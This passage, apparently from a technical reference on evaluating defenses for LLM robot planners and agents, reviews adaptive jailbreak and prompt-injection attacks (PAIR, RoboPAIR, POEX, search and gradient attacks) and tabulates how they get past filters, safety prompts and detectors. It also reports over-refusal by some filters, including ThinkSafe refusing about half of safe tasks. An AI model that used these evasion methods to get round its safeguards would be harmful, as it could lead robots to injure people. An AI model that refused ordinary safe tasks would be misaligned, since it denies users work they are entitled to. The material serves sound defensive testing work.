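Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defense. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model received the methods section of the defense's paper and made five attempts per session, with a score after each. Training then adjusted the model's weights to favor attempts that scored well. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising earlier attempts based on the defended system's output and another model's grade from 1 to 10. The search used up to 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues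 used gradients only against RPO because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable. They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

The table below compares the search attack with a fixed template for eight of the twelve defenses, using 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles simulated email, calendars, chat and travel bookings. An attack succeeds if the assistant carries out the injected task. In each cell, the first figure is the template's success rate and the second is the search attack's. The model MetaSecAlign 70B already includes one of the training defenses, so its top row tests that defense alone.

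| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
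| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

Nasr and colleagues report that fixed attack prompts succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, where the fixed attack template worked only 5% of the time without Spotlighting, so the low rate is mostly due to the underlying model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the template's success rate only from 30% to 28%, so it did very little even against a fixed attack.

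The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so all seven added defenses got a perfect score on the fixed test. The search attack succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time.

The other four defenses were tested on different benchmarks. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, the two jailbreak defenses, and a gradient attack on RPO succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ failed in every case tested. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attack evaded it every time and made the model do a different task from the one assigned, with over 80% accuracy.

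MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarize, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker wasn't told how the defense worked. Once the attacker had the paper and the code, it soon found text that triggered the harmful action only in the first run, and success rose to 95%.

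The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them and the best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Most individual submissions failed. When MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, only 0.4% of submissions worked, so a tester who averaged over attempts would have judged the defense nearly perfect. Participants still broke MELON 69 times across all the models in the contest.

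### Replayed strings and tailored ones on the same defense

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, compared plain attacks with attacks adapted to the defenses, which the robot benchmarks do not do. They tested eight defenses against injected instructions on agents running two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The 100 test cases involved stealing data or causing direct harm, including unauthorized payments and misuse of connected devices such as robots. Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time against the defended agents, whereas a plain injected instruction worked on the undefended Llama agent only 9% of the time.

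Zhan and colleagues also tested two of the defenses, perplexity filtering and paraphrasing, by replaying strings they had optimized against the undefended agent. This is a grade 2 test, and it can be compared with the tailored attack on the same defense. Perplexity filtering blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as the gibberish that gradient attacks tend to produce. Paraphrasing rewords the outside text before the agent reads it.

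| Defense | Agent | Replayed strings | Tailored strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filtering | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filtering | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

A developer who had only replayed the fixed attack strings would have reported that paraphrasing held the Llama agent's attack success rate to 8%. The adaptive attack added a second string, chosen to make the paraphraser output the working attack.

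A fine-tuned detector in the same study flagged 61% of the plain injected instructions. After Zhan and colleagues optimized the strings against both the detector and the agent, it flagged 1% on one agent and 10% on the other. However, they had full access to the models and prompts and tested each defense separately, so the drop could be quite different for a large commercial planner behind several defenses.

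### Defenses that held up better

Adversarial training did best among the image defenses. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy that its developers had claimed. It chooses the model's weights θ to solve

minimize over θ: the average, over training pictures x with label y, of [ max over permitted changes δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and training repeats that attack as the weights change. StruQ and MetaSecAlign also trained on attacks, but their developers generated the examples with fixed rules and weaker optimization. Nasr and colleagues say that only running the attack inside the training loop has made image models meaningfully robust, and only against the kind of attack used in training. Even then, at 47% accuracy, an attacker could get about half the images mislabeled.

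Certified defenses come with a mathematical proof that changes to an input below a stated size cannot alter its label. Athalye and colleagues left two of these defenses out of their study. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that researchers have also designed adaptive attacks against certified defenses, such as the Shadow Attack. The proof covers only changes within the stated size, so a harmful attack that uses a larger change doesn't contradict it. This limits how well certificates could protect a robot, because someone typing instructions can replace the whole sentence.

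Ordinary program code has done well in at least one recent test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model, adapting over hundreds of rounds and making more than 20,000 attacks on nine defense configurations. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used code outside the model to check each reply before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The result is narrow, though, because a program can probably recognize a known secret far more easily than a dangerous plan.

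Developers now often enforce rules on an agent's actions outside the model, but they still test these systems on fixed benchmarks, just as earlier developers tested their filters. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests one of these systems, Progent, against adaptive attacks and argues that confidence in the whole group is premature.

Nasr and colleagues excluded defenses that fix the plan before the model reads any untrusted material, because injected text can't change an existing plan and the attack would fail in most of their scenarios. They say these designs suit only some tasks. The designs also offer no protection when the user is the attacker, as in a robot jailbreak, because the planner then starts from the attacker's instruction.

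### Were the defenses and budgets fair choices?

These results could overstate how often defenses fail if researchers picked ones they expected to break. Tramèr and colleagues say they chose defenses that had passed peer review at a leading conference and that each illustrated a distinct idea, and that they published results for every defense they first selected. Athalye and colleagues came closer to a full count by testing all the defenses at one conference that claimed, without proof, to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Two of those nine held up as claimed, although one had claimed only about 15% accuracy under attack. Nasr and colleagues chose a varied set of defenses.

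None of these is a random sample of defenses, so their failure rates shouldn't be applied to the next defense. Unsuccessful attacks are also harder to publish than successful ones, which probably makes defenses look somewhat worse than they are. These problems matter less for the narrower conclusion that a good score on old attacks is weak evidence that a defense works, because so many defenses that reviewers had found convincing scored well on old attacks and then failed against adapted ones.

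One objection is that real attackers have limited time and computing power. Athalye and colleagues answer that a defense that takes ten seconds to fool is not usefully more robust than one that takes one second. When developers dismissed a stronger attack as computationally "impossible", Athalye and colleagues ran it, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defense can provide real security by making attacks require too much computation, as in cryptography, but they don't count a defense that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in a day.

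Successful attacks often needed few queries. On undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack needed a median of 13 queries in the scenarios where it succeeded. PIGuard, the most resistant filter on that model, raised the median to 46. The highest median for any combination of defense and model was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. If each attempt on a robot took two minutes, 46 attempts would take about an hour and a half. That is an obstacle to a casual prankster, but not to someone who owns the robot or can practice on another of the same model.

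PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

### Stronger models and stronger attackers

Models themselves have become harder to attack since 2025. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that fixed injection attacks had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. Even attacks written by skilled people in a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time when testers transfer them to recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

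They then built a stronger attacker, in which teams of language-model agents search in parallel, share notes and reuse strategies that have worked before. It could reliably get models to follow injected instructions, including models that had looked robust on public benchmarks. Every target was less resistant to more capable attackers. Test results for robot defenses can therefore also go out of date as attackers improve, and a defense's success against a GPT-4o attacker in 2024 is little evidence of how it would hold against the models available now.

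Two features of the study limit this conclusion. Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacker harmless goals, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring task, so that a model's reluctance to do harm wouldn't be mistaken for resistance to injection. They also switched off the protections that Google runs outside the Gemini models. The layered classifiers that AI laboratories place around their own models may therefore do better than these results suggest. The closest equivalent that Nasr and colleagues tested was Model Armor, Google's commercial filter, which failed 90% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also report that combining several filters didn't stop their attacks.

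### From this record to a new robot defense

The record of earlier defenses helps show how much a good score on replayed prompts should raise confidence in a new defense, though it can't show that a particular robot defense is broken. Suppose that one new defense in five is strong, and that every strong defense and four out of five weak ones pass the replay test. Passing then raises the chance that a defense is strong from 20% to only about 24%. With a tougher test that every strong defense but only one weak defense in ten could pass, the chance would rise to 71%. These inputs are invented, but the GPT-5 Mini results are an extreme case of the same problem, because every defense passed and so did the setup with no defense.

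Tests labeled adaptive can still understate how often attacks succeed. Nearly all of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had passed adaptive tests run by their developers.

The inference to robots is strongest for instruction filters and safety prompts. An instruction filter such as Llama Guard is a trained text classifier, like the four filters that Nasr and colleagues broke, and a safety prompt works the same way on a robot as on a chatbot. I see no reason why either would be harder to break when the model controls a robot.

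An attack on a robot has to produce an executable plan, not only words. The AgentDojo attacks similarly had to produce working tool calls, and they still got past the defenses. Longer sequences may be a bigger obstacle. In Zhan and colleagues' data-stealing cases, the agent had to fetch private data and then send it to the attacker. On the Vicuna agent, adaptive attacks raised average success from 48% to 90% at the first step but only from 64% to 75% at the second, because the strings were optimized for the first step alone. Robot tasks in the household benchmark take about five steps, so an attacker would have to optimize for the whole sequence.

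The attacks also differed in the feedback they received. The search attack on the filters received each filter's confidence score, which a robot would be unlikely to reveal. The contest participants succeeded with less information. They could watch the assistant's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them which defense, if any, was present.

The evidence on plan checkers and action monitors that apply fixed rules in code is limited and mixed. The reply checker that held through 15,000 attacks only had to look for known secrets, while a robot's rule checker has to judge a plan against a map of rooms, objects and people. If the map is wrong or a rule leaves something out, the checker can allow a harmful plan even when its code works correctly.

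## How an adaptive attack on a defended robot planner works

An adaptive attack is a search in which the attacker tries an input on the defended robot, uses the result to choose the next input, and continues until one works or the budget runs out. RoboPAIR and POEX, two well-known attacks on robot planners, began as searches against robots with no separate filter or checker. When a defense is added, the input must also get past it, but the defense's responses can help the attacker find an input that does.

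### The search loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores each by how close it came to the goal, selects the most promising, and updates whatever generates the next batch. Nasr and colleagues used different versions of this loop to break the twelve language-model defenses they tested.

Adaptive attacks differ mainly in what they update. A gradient attack changes the text itself, often one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When a language model runs the search, the update changes which earlier attempts the model reads before writing new ones. Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model's weights. People do much the same informally when they keep the parts of a prompt that seemed to work and rewrite the rest.

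The scores an attacker can use depend on their access to the model. Some attackers can see inside the model and compute gradients, while others see its outputs and their probabilities. Someone talking to a commercial robot normally sees only the final output.

### PAIR

Older gradient attacks on chatbots needed hundreds of thousands of queries for each harmful request. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR as a cheaper method that needs no access to the model's insides. It uses three language models. The attacker writes a prompt, the target responds, and the judge decides whether the response meets the harmful objective. The attacker is looking for

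a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is the target's response to P.

If the judge returns 0, the prompt, the response and the verdict go into the attacker's conversation history. The attacker then writes a new prompt and a short assessment of whether it improves on the last one. The target receives each prompt without the earlier ones in its context.

In the 2024 revision of their paper, Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations for each objective, each with at most three rounds, so an objective could use up to 90 queries. PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful objectives against Vicuna, a small open model, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2. Successful attacks took an average of 10 queries on Vicuna and 24 on GPT-4.

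Most successes came in the first or second round of a conversation. Longer conversations added few successes, and beyond about 50 rounds the attacker tended to get stuck repeating itself. Trying many different openings was therefore more effective than refining a single one. This could change when a defense blocks nearly all the openings.

The search also depends on the judge. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with expert labels on 100 prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, 88% of the time, but it counted 16% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks, an error that stops the search at a prompt that doesn't work. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, which made that error in only 7% of the harmless cases but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Missing jailbreaks makes an attack look weaker than it is.

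Chao and colleagues also tested PAIR against two chatbot defenses, but only by replaying prompts from undefended models. SmoothLLM, which runs several randomly altered copies of each prompt, reduced PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 from 48% to 25%.

### What RoboPAIR adds

Robey and colleagues give two reasons why PAIR does badly on robots. Its prompts tend to be requests for information, such as a story or a tutorial, when the attacker needs actions. When the prompts do produce actions, these are often unsuited to the robot's surroundings or require functions that the robot doesn't have.

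RoboPAIR gives the attacker model a list of the robot's functions and some examples of harmful actions. The judge's instructions tell it to consider whether the response contains code. A fourth model, the syntax checker, rates the response from 1 to 10, where 10 means that every function in it is on the robot's list. The judge also scores from 1 to 10, and the search stops only when both scores reach their thresholds. Otherwise the attacker receives both scores, which can show that a response was harmful but not executable, or executable but not harmful.

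Robey and colleagues set both thresholds at 10 and allowed ten rounds. If no prompt met the thresholds, they used the one with the highest scores. GPT-4 served as attacker, judge and syntax checker, and two human experts reviewed every jailbreak. RoboPAIR runs a single conversation because robots usually can't process many queries at once.

The syntax checker tests only whether the robot could run the code. It can't determine whether a path is clear or whether anyone would be hurt.

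### Three robots in 2024

Robey and colleagues tested each attack five times on each of seven harmful actions, for 35 attempts per robot. None of the robots had an added defense. The "asked again" column gives results for the method described earlier for the Jackal, in which the tester repeats a refused request with fewer details.

| Robot and model | Attacker's access | Asked directly | Asked again | Template | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
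|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, NVIDIA's self-driving model | Full, including weights | 5 | 35 | 33 | 9 | 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, GPT-4o | System prompt and architecture | 1 | 32 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Unitree Go2, GPT-3.5 | Voice commands only | 3 | 34 | 31 | 17 | 35 |

The three perfect scores measure different things. Dolphins received short video clips and only had to write a dangerous driving plan, so no car moved. On the Go2, an attack counted as a success only if the robot physically carried out the action. In one of the Jackal's seven tasks, the robot had to find the place where a bomb would do the most harm, and in the published example its final plan was a single call reporting a location.

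The Go2 result also came from transferred prompts. Robey and colleagues couldn't easily run a search by voice, so they ran it on OpenAI's models with the system prompt they had extracted from the robot, then read the finished prompts into the Go2's phone app. They weren't certain which model the robot used, but RoboPAIR succeeded 35 times out of 35 whether they had searched on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Transferred prompts can evidently work very well when the substitute closely resembles the real system.

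The simpler methods worked nearly as often as RoboPAIR, which led Robey and colleagues to ask whether automated attacks on these robots were necessary. The experiment shows that RoboPAIR fixed PAIR's problem with robot functions. It is much weaker evidence of how much feedback helps against a defense, because it included no defense and the fixed prompts left little room for improvement.

### Results on newer planners

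RoboPAIR's prompts did less well in the two 2026 benchmarks described earlier, but planners haven't necessarily become harder to jailbreak. The benchmarks counted success differently, and the Gemini model's one-word verdicts contained no function calls for a syntax checker to rate.

Planners can also differ greatly in how often they accept plain harmful instructions. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2024, revised August 2025), in *POEX*, tested 20 language models as planners for a robot arm. With a typical robot prompt and no attack, GPT-4o accepted 90% of the harmful instructions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 73%. The Jackal's GPT-4o planner, by contrast, had refused 34 of 35 direct requests. The tasks differed, but the planner's standing instructions probably mattered too. In *POEX*, GPT-4o accepted only 23% when the prompt didn't assign it the role of robot code generator. A success rate for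 an adaptive attack therefore needs a no-attack baseline from the same planner with the same prompt.

### POEX

POEX keeps the harmful instruction unchanged and searches for a short string of words to add to the end. Lu and colleagues developed it after testing GCG, a gradient attack that searches for a suffix that makes a chatbot begin its answer by agreeing. They ran GCG on three small open models with a safety prompt. On Ministral-8B, a scorer made for chatbot jailbreaks counted every attack as a success, but only 55% of the plans were both harmful and executable. On Llama-3-8B, the figures were 56% and 17%. The other plans contained mistakes such as actions in the wrong order.

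POEX doesn't aim for a particular opening sentence. It compares the internal state of the same model in two situations:

L(s) = −cos( h(safety prompt, instruction + s), h(permissive prompt, instruction) )

Here s is the suffix and h is the list of numbers the model's last layer produces at the last token of the input. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so minimizing L makes the guarded model's state resemble that of a model with permission to comply. The permissive prompt also discourages made-up functions and faulty plans, which steers the search toward plans that can run.

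In each round, POEX computes how replacing each token of the suffix would change L, then makes one of the most promising replacements. The suffix has ten tokens, all from English words, so that a speech recognizer can pick them up. Four language-model evaluators then check that the planner accepted the instruction, that the plan is harmful, that its steps are logical, and that it contains nothing superfluous. The search stops once the first three conditions hold.

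Across three open models, POEX got the planner to accept 70% of 150 harmful instructions and to produce executable harmful plans for 60%. Under the safety prompt, on what appear to be the same three models, plain instructions led to executable harmful plans 26% of the time on average, and GCG did so 42% of the time. POEX includes the safety prompt in its calculation at every step, so it is an adaptive attack on that prompt, at least on models whose weights the attacker has.

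An attacker can't compute gradients on a commercial planner, so they find a suffix on an open model and then use it on the planner. Lu and colleagues report that suffixes still work on models whose internals are hidden. But the attacker stops searching for a better suffix once they move it to another model, as in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

### Four conditions at once

On a defended robot, an input has to do four things. It must get past the defense, the planner must comply, the robot must be able to run the plan, and the harm must follow. For an input x and a given state of the surroundings, let D, C, E and H equal 1 when these conditions hold and 0 when they don't. The attacker wants to

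maximize over permitted inputs x: J(x) = P(D = 1, C = 1, E = 1, H = 1 | x).

The probability allows for randomness in the planner, the defense and the world. It can also be written as a product:

J(x) = P(D) · P(C | D) · P(E | D, C) · P(H | D, C, E),

where each factor is the chance that a condition holds for this input, given that the ones before it do. If each factor is 80%, J is only 41%.

Multiplying success rates from separate tests of the filter and the planner can give the wrong joint success rate. Suppose one prompt always makes the planner produce a harmful plan but never passes the filter, while another always passes the filter but leads to a harmless plan. Half the prompts pass and half the plans are harmful, so multiplying gives 25%, but the actual rate is zero because neither prompt does both. Rewording a prompt can create this conflict, as conceptual deception may have done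 in the simulator benchmark. Huang and colleagues note that robots sometimes behave differently even when two ordinary commands mean the same thing, so a small change made to pass the filter can also change the plan.

D may contain several conditions. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes the SafePlan defense, which first screens the prompt and later verifies the finished plan against conditions it has generated, so an attack has to pass both checks. The same paper describes a motion filter that overrides a robot's path and keeps it as close to the original as safety allows. Such a filter may never block anything, in which case the attacker needs an action that is still harmful after the correction.

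RoboPAIR already handles two scores, so a tester can add a third for the defense. Without it, the search optimizes only for the planner. Ravichandran and colleagues ran adaptive versions of RoboPAIR against RoboGuard. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate that blocks any action outside a robot's signed mission, and tests it against an attacker that injects text to make the planner exceed the mission. Both the attacker and the planner were Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The attacker rewrote its text after seeing the planner's previous response. It got 36 unauthorized actions in 60 trials, a lower rate than fixed templates achieved, and the gate blocked all 36.

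If the attacker saw only the planner's responses, nothing in its search favored actions that the gate would accept. The result is then better evidence about the planner than about the gate, which may still be sound.

### What different kinds of feedback reveal

If a defense gives no feedback, the attacker sees only that the robot doesn't move. The filter may have blocked the instruction, the planner may have refused it, or the plan may have contained an error, and the attacker can't tell which of these problems to work on.

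A yes or no from the defense shows the attacker whether it blocked an attempt, but not how close the attempt came to passing. If each rewrite had an independent 2% chance of passing, the attacker would need 50 tries on average. At 0.01%, the average would be 10,000.

An attacker can sometimes turn many yes-or-no answers into a graded score. *SALSA* (2026), an attack on text models, scores a suffix by the share of randomly chosen queries on which it causes a policy violation. An attacker could use the same averaging to compare how often two wordings pass a filter, but this is slow when passes are rare. Reliably telling a 2% pass rate from a 4% one takes roughly 1,100 tries of each wording. At two minutes a try, each wording would take about a day and a half of robot time.

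A refusal is much more useful to the attacker when it comes with a reason. If the filter reports that an instruction involves heat near something flammable, the attacker's language model can change that part and leave the rest alone. Even if the defense gives no reason, the planner often includes one when it refuses. PAIR's attacker reads the target's whole response, so it gets far more information than the judge's score alone.

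Verdicts on individual actions can shrink the search enormously. Suppose a plan has five steps, each step can take ten forms, and only one form of each will pass. With a single verdict on the whole plan, the attacker may have to try 100,000 combinations. With a separate verdict on every step, ten attempts are enough, because the attacker can test a new form of all five steps each time. An action monitor that halts the robot at the first forbidden step falls in between, at no more than 46 attempts. It doesn't have to send any message, since the attacker can see where the robot stopped. (This assumes that the defense judges each step by itself. If the verdict on one step depends on the others, the search takes longer.)

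Developers can't remove all this feedback. Someone with an honest request needs to know why the robot refused it, and the planner needs details about what was wrong with its plan to produce a better one. But if the system sends the reason back to the planner and lets it try again, the planner may revise a harmful plan until it passes, leaving the attacker with less to do.

### An example with invented numbers

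Suppose a filter gives each prompt a risk score and blocks it at 50 or above. A tester replays 100 stored prompts, each optimized earlier against the undefended planner for a different harmful goal. Two score 40 and pass. The other 98 score 80, so only 2% get through in the replay test.

The tester runs a ten-round search from each stored prompt. In every round, a language model rewrites the current prompt, and the rewrite is equally likely to lower or raise the score by 10 points. An attacker who can see the score keeps only the rewrites that lower it. Getting from 80 to 40 takes four such rewrites, and the chance of at least four in ten rounds is 83%. An attacker who sees only "blocked" can't tell which rewrites lowered the score and keeps them all, so the score moves up and down at random.

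| Test | Goals with a prompt that passes, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One stored prompt per goal | 2 |
| Ten stored prompts per goal, each with an independent 2% chance | 18 |
| Ten-round search, yes or no only | 24 |
| Ten-round search, score visible | 83 |
| Hundred-round search, yes or no only | 70 |

The second row shows that extra tries alone explain only a small part of the difference between 2 and 83. Most of it comes from the attacker seeing the score. Hiding the score reduces the ten-round result to 24 without changing which prompts the filter blocks, though a developer might report the drop as a large improvement in security. With a hundred rounds, the attacker who sees only yes or no reaches 70 goals.

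Passing the filter is only one of the four conditions. If half of the passing prompts no longer made the robot do the harm, the visible-score search would succeed on about 40 goals. A better search would also score the planner's response and the plan, and reject rewrites that passed the filter but made the attack fail.

Feedback changes S(B), the share of goals that a search achieves within its budget. It doesn't change W, the true worst case, because the same working inputs exist with or without feedback. A failed search based on yes-or-no answers is therefore especially weak evidence that a defense is sound, since it would often fail even if working inputs were fairly common.

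Slowing the search down does little against an attacker who can build a copy of the defense, because they don't have to search on the robot. Llama Guard's weights are public, for instance, so anyone can run it privately and read the probability it assigns to each verdict. The attacker can use those probabilities to guide the search and send only the finished prompts to the robot, much as Robey and colleagues did with the Go2.

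## Instruction filters and safety prompts

Instruction filters and safety prompts rely on a language model to recognize harmful requests, and developers have tested them mostly on prepared lists of instructions. The main exception is Llama Guard 3 Vision, whose developers attacked it directly, although they used chatbot conversations instead of robot commands. The attacks raised the share of harmful text prompts that it labeled safe from 4% to 72%.

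### How each defense reaches a verdict

Llama Guard 3 Vision (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) is Meta's filter for chatbots that accept images. It is an 11-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 22,500 labeled prompts with images and about 40,000 labeled replies. The filter receives a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's prompt or the chatbot's reply. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories that apply.

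Its 13 categories suit chatbots. They include violent crime, vandalism and privacy violations, but also defamation and false claims about elections. None covers a request to heat a metal bowl in a microwave, which is dangerous but not a crime.

*EMBGuard* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a classifier of the same name for physical hazards of this kind. The classifier takes a camera image and one proposed action, and outputs whether the action is risky, which of seven types of risk applies (such as fire or electric shock), and a short description of the hazard. If a plant stands on a windowsill above a power strip, for example, watering the plant is risky but moving the power strip isn't. Without the power strip, watering the plant is safe. The 15,100 training examples include all these variations, so the model has to learn to judge the action and the scene together. The versions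 with 2 and 4 billion parameters each take less than a second per verdict.

MADRA, the debate filter described earlier, uses only text. In one published example, the instruction is to microwave an egg. One debater calls this normal cooking, while two warn that the egg could explode. The critic scores their arguments at 48, 79 and 91 out of 100, the first debater changes its verdict, and all three agree that the task is unsafe. Wang, Zhao and Zhang report that the debaters agree from the start on 62% of instructions and within three rounds on 95%.

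The debaters' prompt instructs them to judge only the explicit wording and never assume the worst case. It also lists twelve hazards and directs them to treat anything else as safe. These rules should reduce false alarms, but most of the listed hazards are household accidents and damage, such as fires, spills and broken objects. Read literally, the prompt requires the debaters to pass an instruction to film someone secretly or block an emergency exit.

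*Advancing Embodied Agent Security* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents Pinpoint, a filter that works inside the planner. The planner is a language model, and each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. Pinpoint takes the numbers from a middle layer, such as the tenth, and combines only those for the tokens in the user's instruction. A small classifier then labels the result safe or malicious. If the label is "malicious", the planner stops and returns a fixed refusal. The check takes about two milliseconds because the planner has already done most of the computation.

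Pinpoint isolates the instruction because each robot has its own long system prompt, and a classifier trained with one prompt may fail with another. The method needs access to the planner's internals, so developers who use GPT-4o through a commercial API can't use it.

The Google safety prompt, which Yeke and colleagues tested in RoboJailBench, works without a separate classifier. They attribute it to *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark of physical dangers based partly on injury reports. The prompt tells the model that it is observing the real world, with real people in it, and is not in a simulation, game or film. It also warns that an instruction may contain text arguing otherwise. It lists no hazards and doesn't ask the model to refuse anything.

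SafeAgentBench, the task collection by Yin and colleagues, comes with a defense called ThinkSafe. Wang and colleagues list it among methods that add reminders or risk checks to the planner's prompt, while Wang, Zhao and Zhang describe it as a separate check by a single language model. The difference matters because an attacker would have to get past a separate check in addition to the planner, whereas a reminder only changes the planner's prompt.

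### What the developers and others tested

The table uses the four grades of test from the start of this reference. "No attack" means the test used ordinary hazardous instructions or scenes, making it weaker than a grade 1 test.

| Defense | Prompt source | Did the attack use the defense? | Budget | Reported result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text | Gradient search (GCG) on 100 harmful conversations | Yes | Full access to weights; an added suffix | Harmful prompts labeled safe rose from 4% to 72% | 3 |
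| Llama Guard 3 Vision, images | Gradient search (PGD) on 100 harmful conversations | Yes | Full access to weights; small pixel changes | Harmful prompts labeled safe rose from 21% to 70% | 3 |
| EMBGuard (4B) | 329 real photographs, each with a proposed action | No | No search | 54% of verdicts correct | No attack |
| MADRA on GPT-4o | Plain hazardous instructions | No | No search | 97% rejected, along with 15% of safe ones | No attack |
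| Pinpoint | Prepared datasets, one with rewordings modeled on BadRobot | No | No search | 94.58% average accuracy | 1 |
| ThinkSafe, tested by Wang, Zhao and Zhang | Plain hazardous and safe instructions | No | No search | About half of safe tasks refused | No attack |
| Google prompt, tested by Yeke and colleagues | BadRobot templates and stored RoboPAIR prompts | No | RoboPAIR's search most likely ran on the undefended model | 0–100% success, depending on the attack and images | 1 and 2 |

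No adaptive test turned up for EMBGuard, MADRA, Pinpoint or either safety prompt, though a wider search of later work might find one.

PGD, the image attack on Llama Guard, changes pixels to make a "safe" verdict more likely. For the 70% figure, the attack could move each color value by at most 8 steps on a 0-to-255 scale, and much larger changes raised the figure to 82%. Llama Guard did better when it judged the chatbot's reply and the attacker could change only the prompt. In that setup, the share of harmful replies it labeled safe rose from 16% to 30% under the text attack and from 6% to 27% under the strongest image attack.

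Chi and colleagues regard these results as a reasonable upper bound on what real attackers could achieve, since their attacker had the weights and knew the chatbot's reply. That bound seems too low, because both algorithms are general-purpose and a search designed for Llama Guard might do better. On the other hand, the attack only had to fool the filter. The tests didn't check whether a chatbot would still follow a request with an optimized suffix, or whether a robot planner would turn it into a working plan.

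Even without an attacker, EMBGuard was only 54% accurate on ordinary photographs, close to what guessing would achieve on a set with roughly equal numbers of risky and safe scenes. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 58% and labeled 83% of the harmless scenes risky, while people who judged a sample of the photographs scored 86%. EMBGuard scored 71% on generated images like those in its training set. If a filter makes this many mistakes on ordinary photographs, an attacker may not have to search much to find a failure.

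One of MADRA's test sets contains 400 instructions labeled "adversarial safe". These are harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as putting a ceramic bowl in the microwave instead of a metal one. They test whether the filter refuses too much, and no attacker is involved. MADRA's rejection rate for safe instructions depended heavily on which models took part in the debate, ranging from 3.5% to 36% across the combinations that Wang, Zhao and Zhang tried.

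Wang, Yan and colleagues, who developed Pinpoint, came closest to planning for a known robot attack. They built a drone dataset for both training and testing, with 9,435 instructions, of which 4,875 are harmful. GPT-4 wrote them, and a Llama model then reworded them, partly by imitating BadRobot's conceptual deception. Training on such rewordings is sensible, but if the test examples came from the same model and method, Pinpoint's accuracy partly measures how well it recognizes that Llama model's style.

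### The filters in the household simulator

The October 2026 benchmark provides the best independent comparison. The table shows averages over its five attacks, with each filter screening the instruction before planning. "Passed" is the share of harmful instructions that the filter let through, and "harm" is the share that led to harm in the simulator. The last column gives false positive rates from the runs with the DeepSeek planner.

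| Filter and input | Passed, GPT-4o planner | Harm, GPT-4o planner | Passed, DeepSeek planner | Harm, DeepSeek planner | Safe instructions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 48% | – | 42% | – |
| Llama Guard, text | 40% | 20% | 40% | 18% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard, text and image | 54% | 29% | 55% | 25% | 1.7% |
| EMBGuard, text | 33% | 20% | 32% | 17% | 18.1% |
| EMBGuard, text and image | 64% | 32% | 65% | 30% | Below 18.1% |
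| MADRA, text | 22% | 13% | 48% | 25% | 5.7% |

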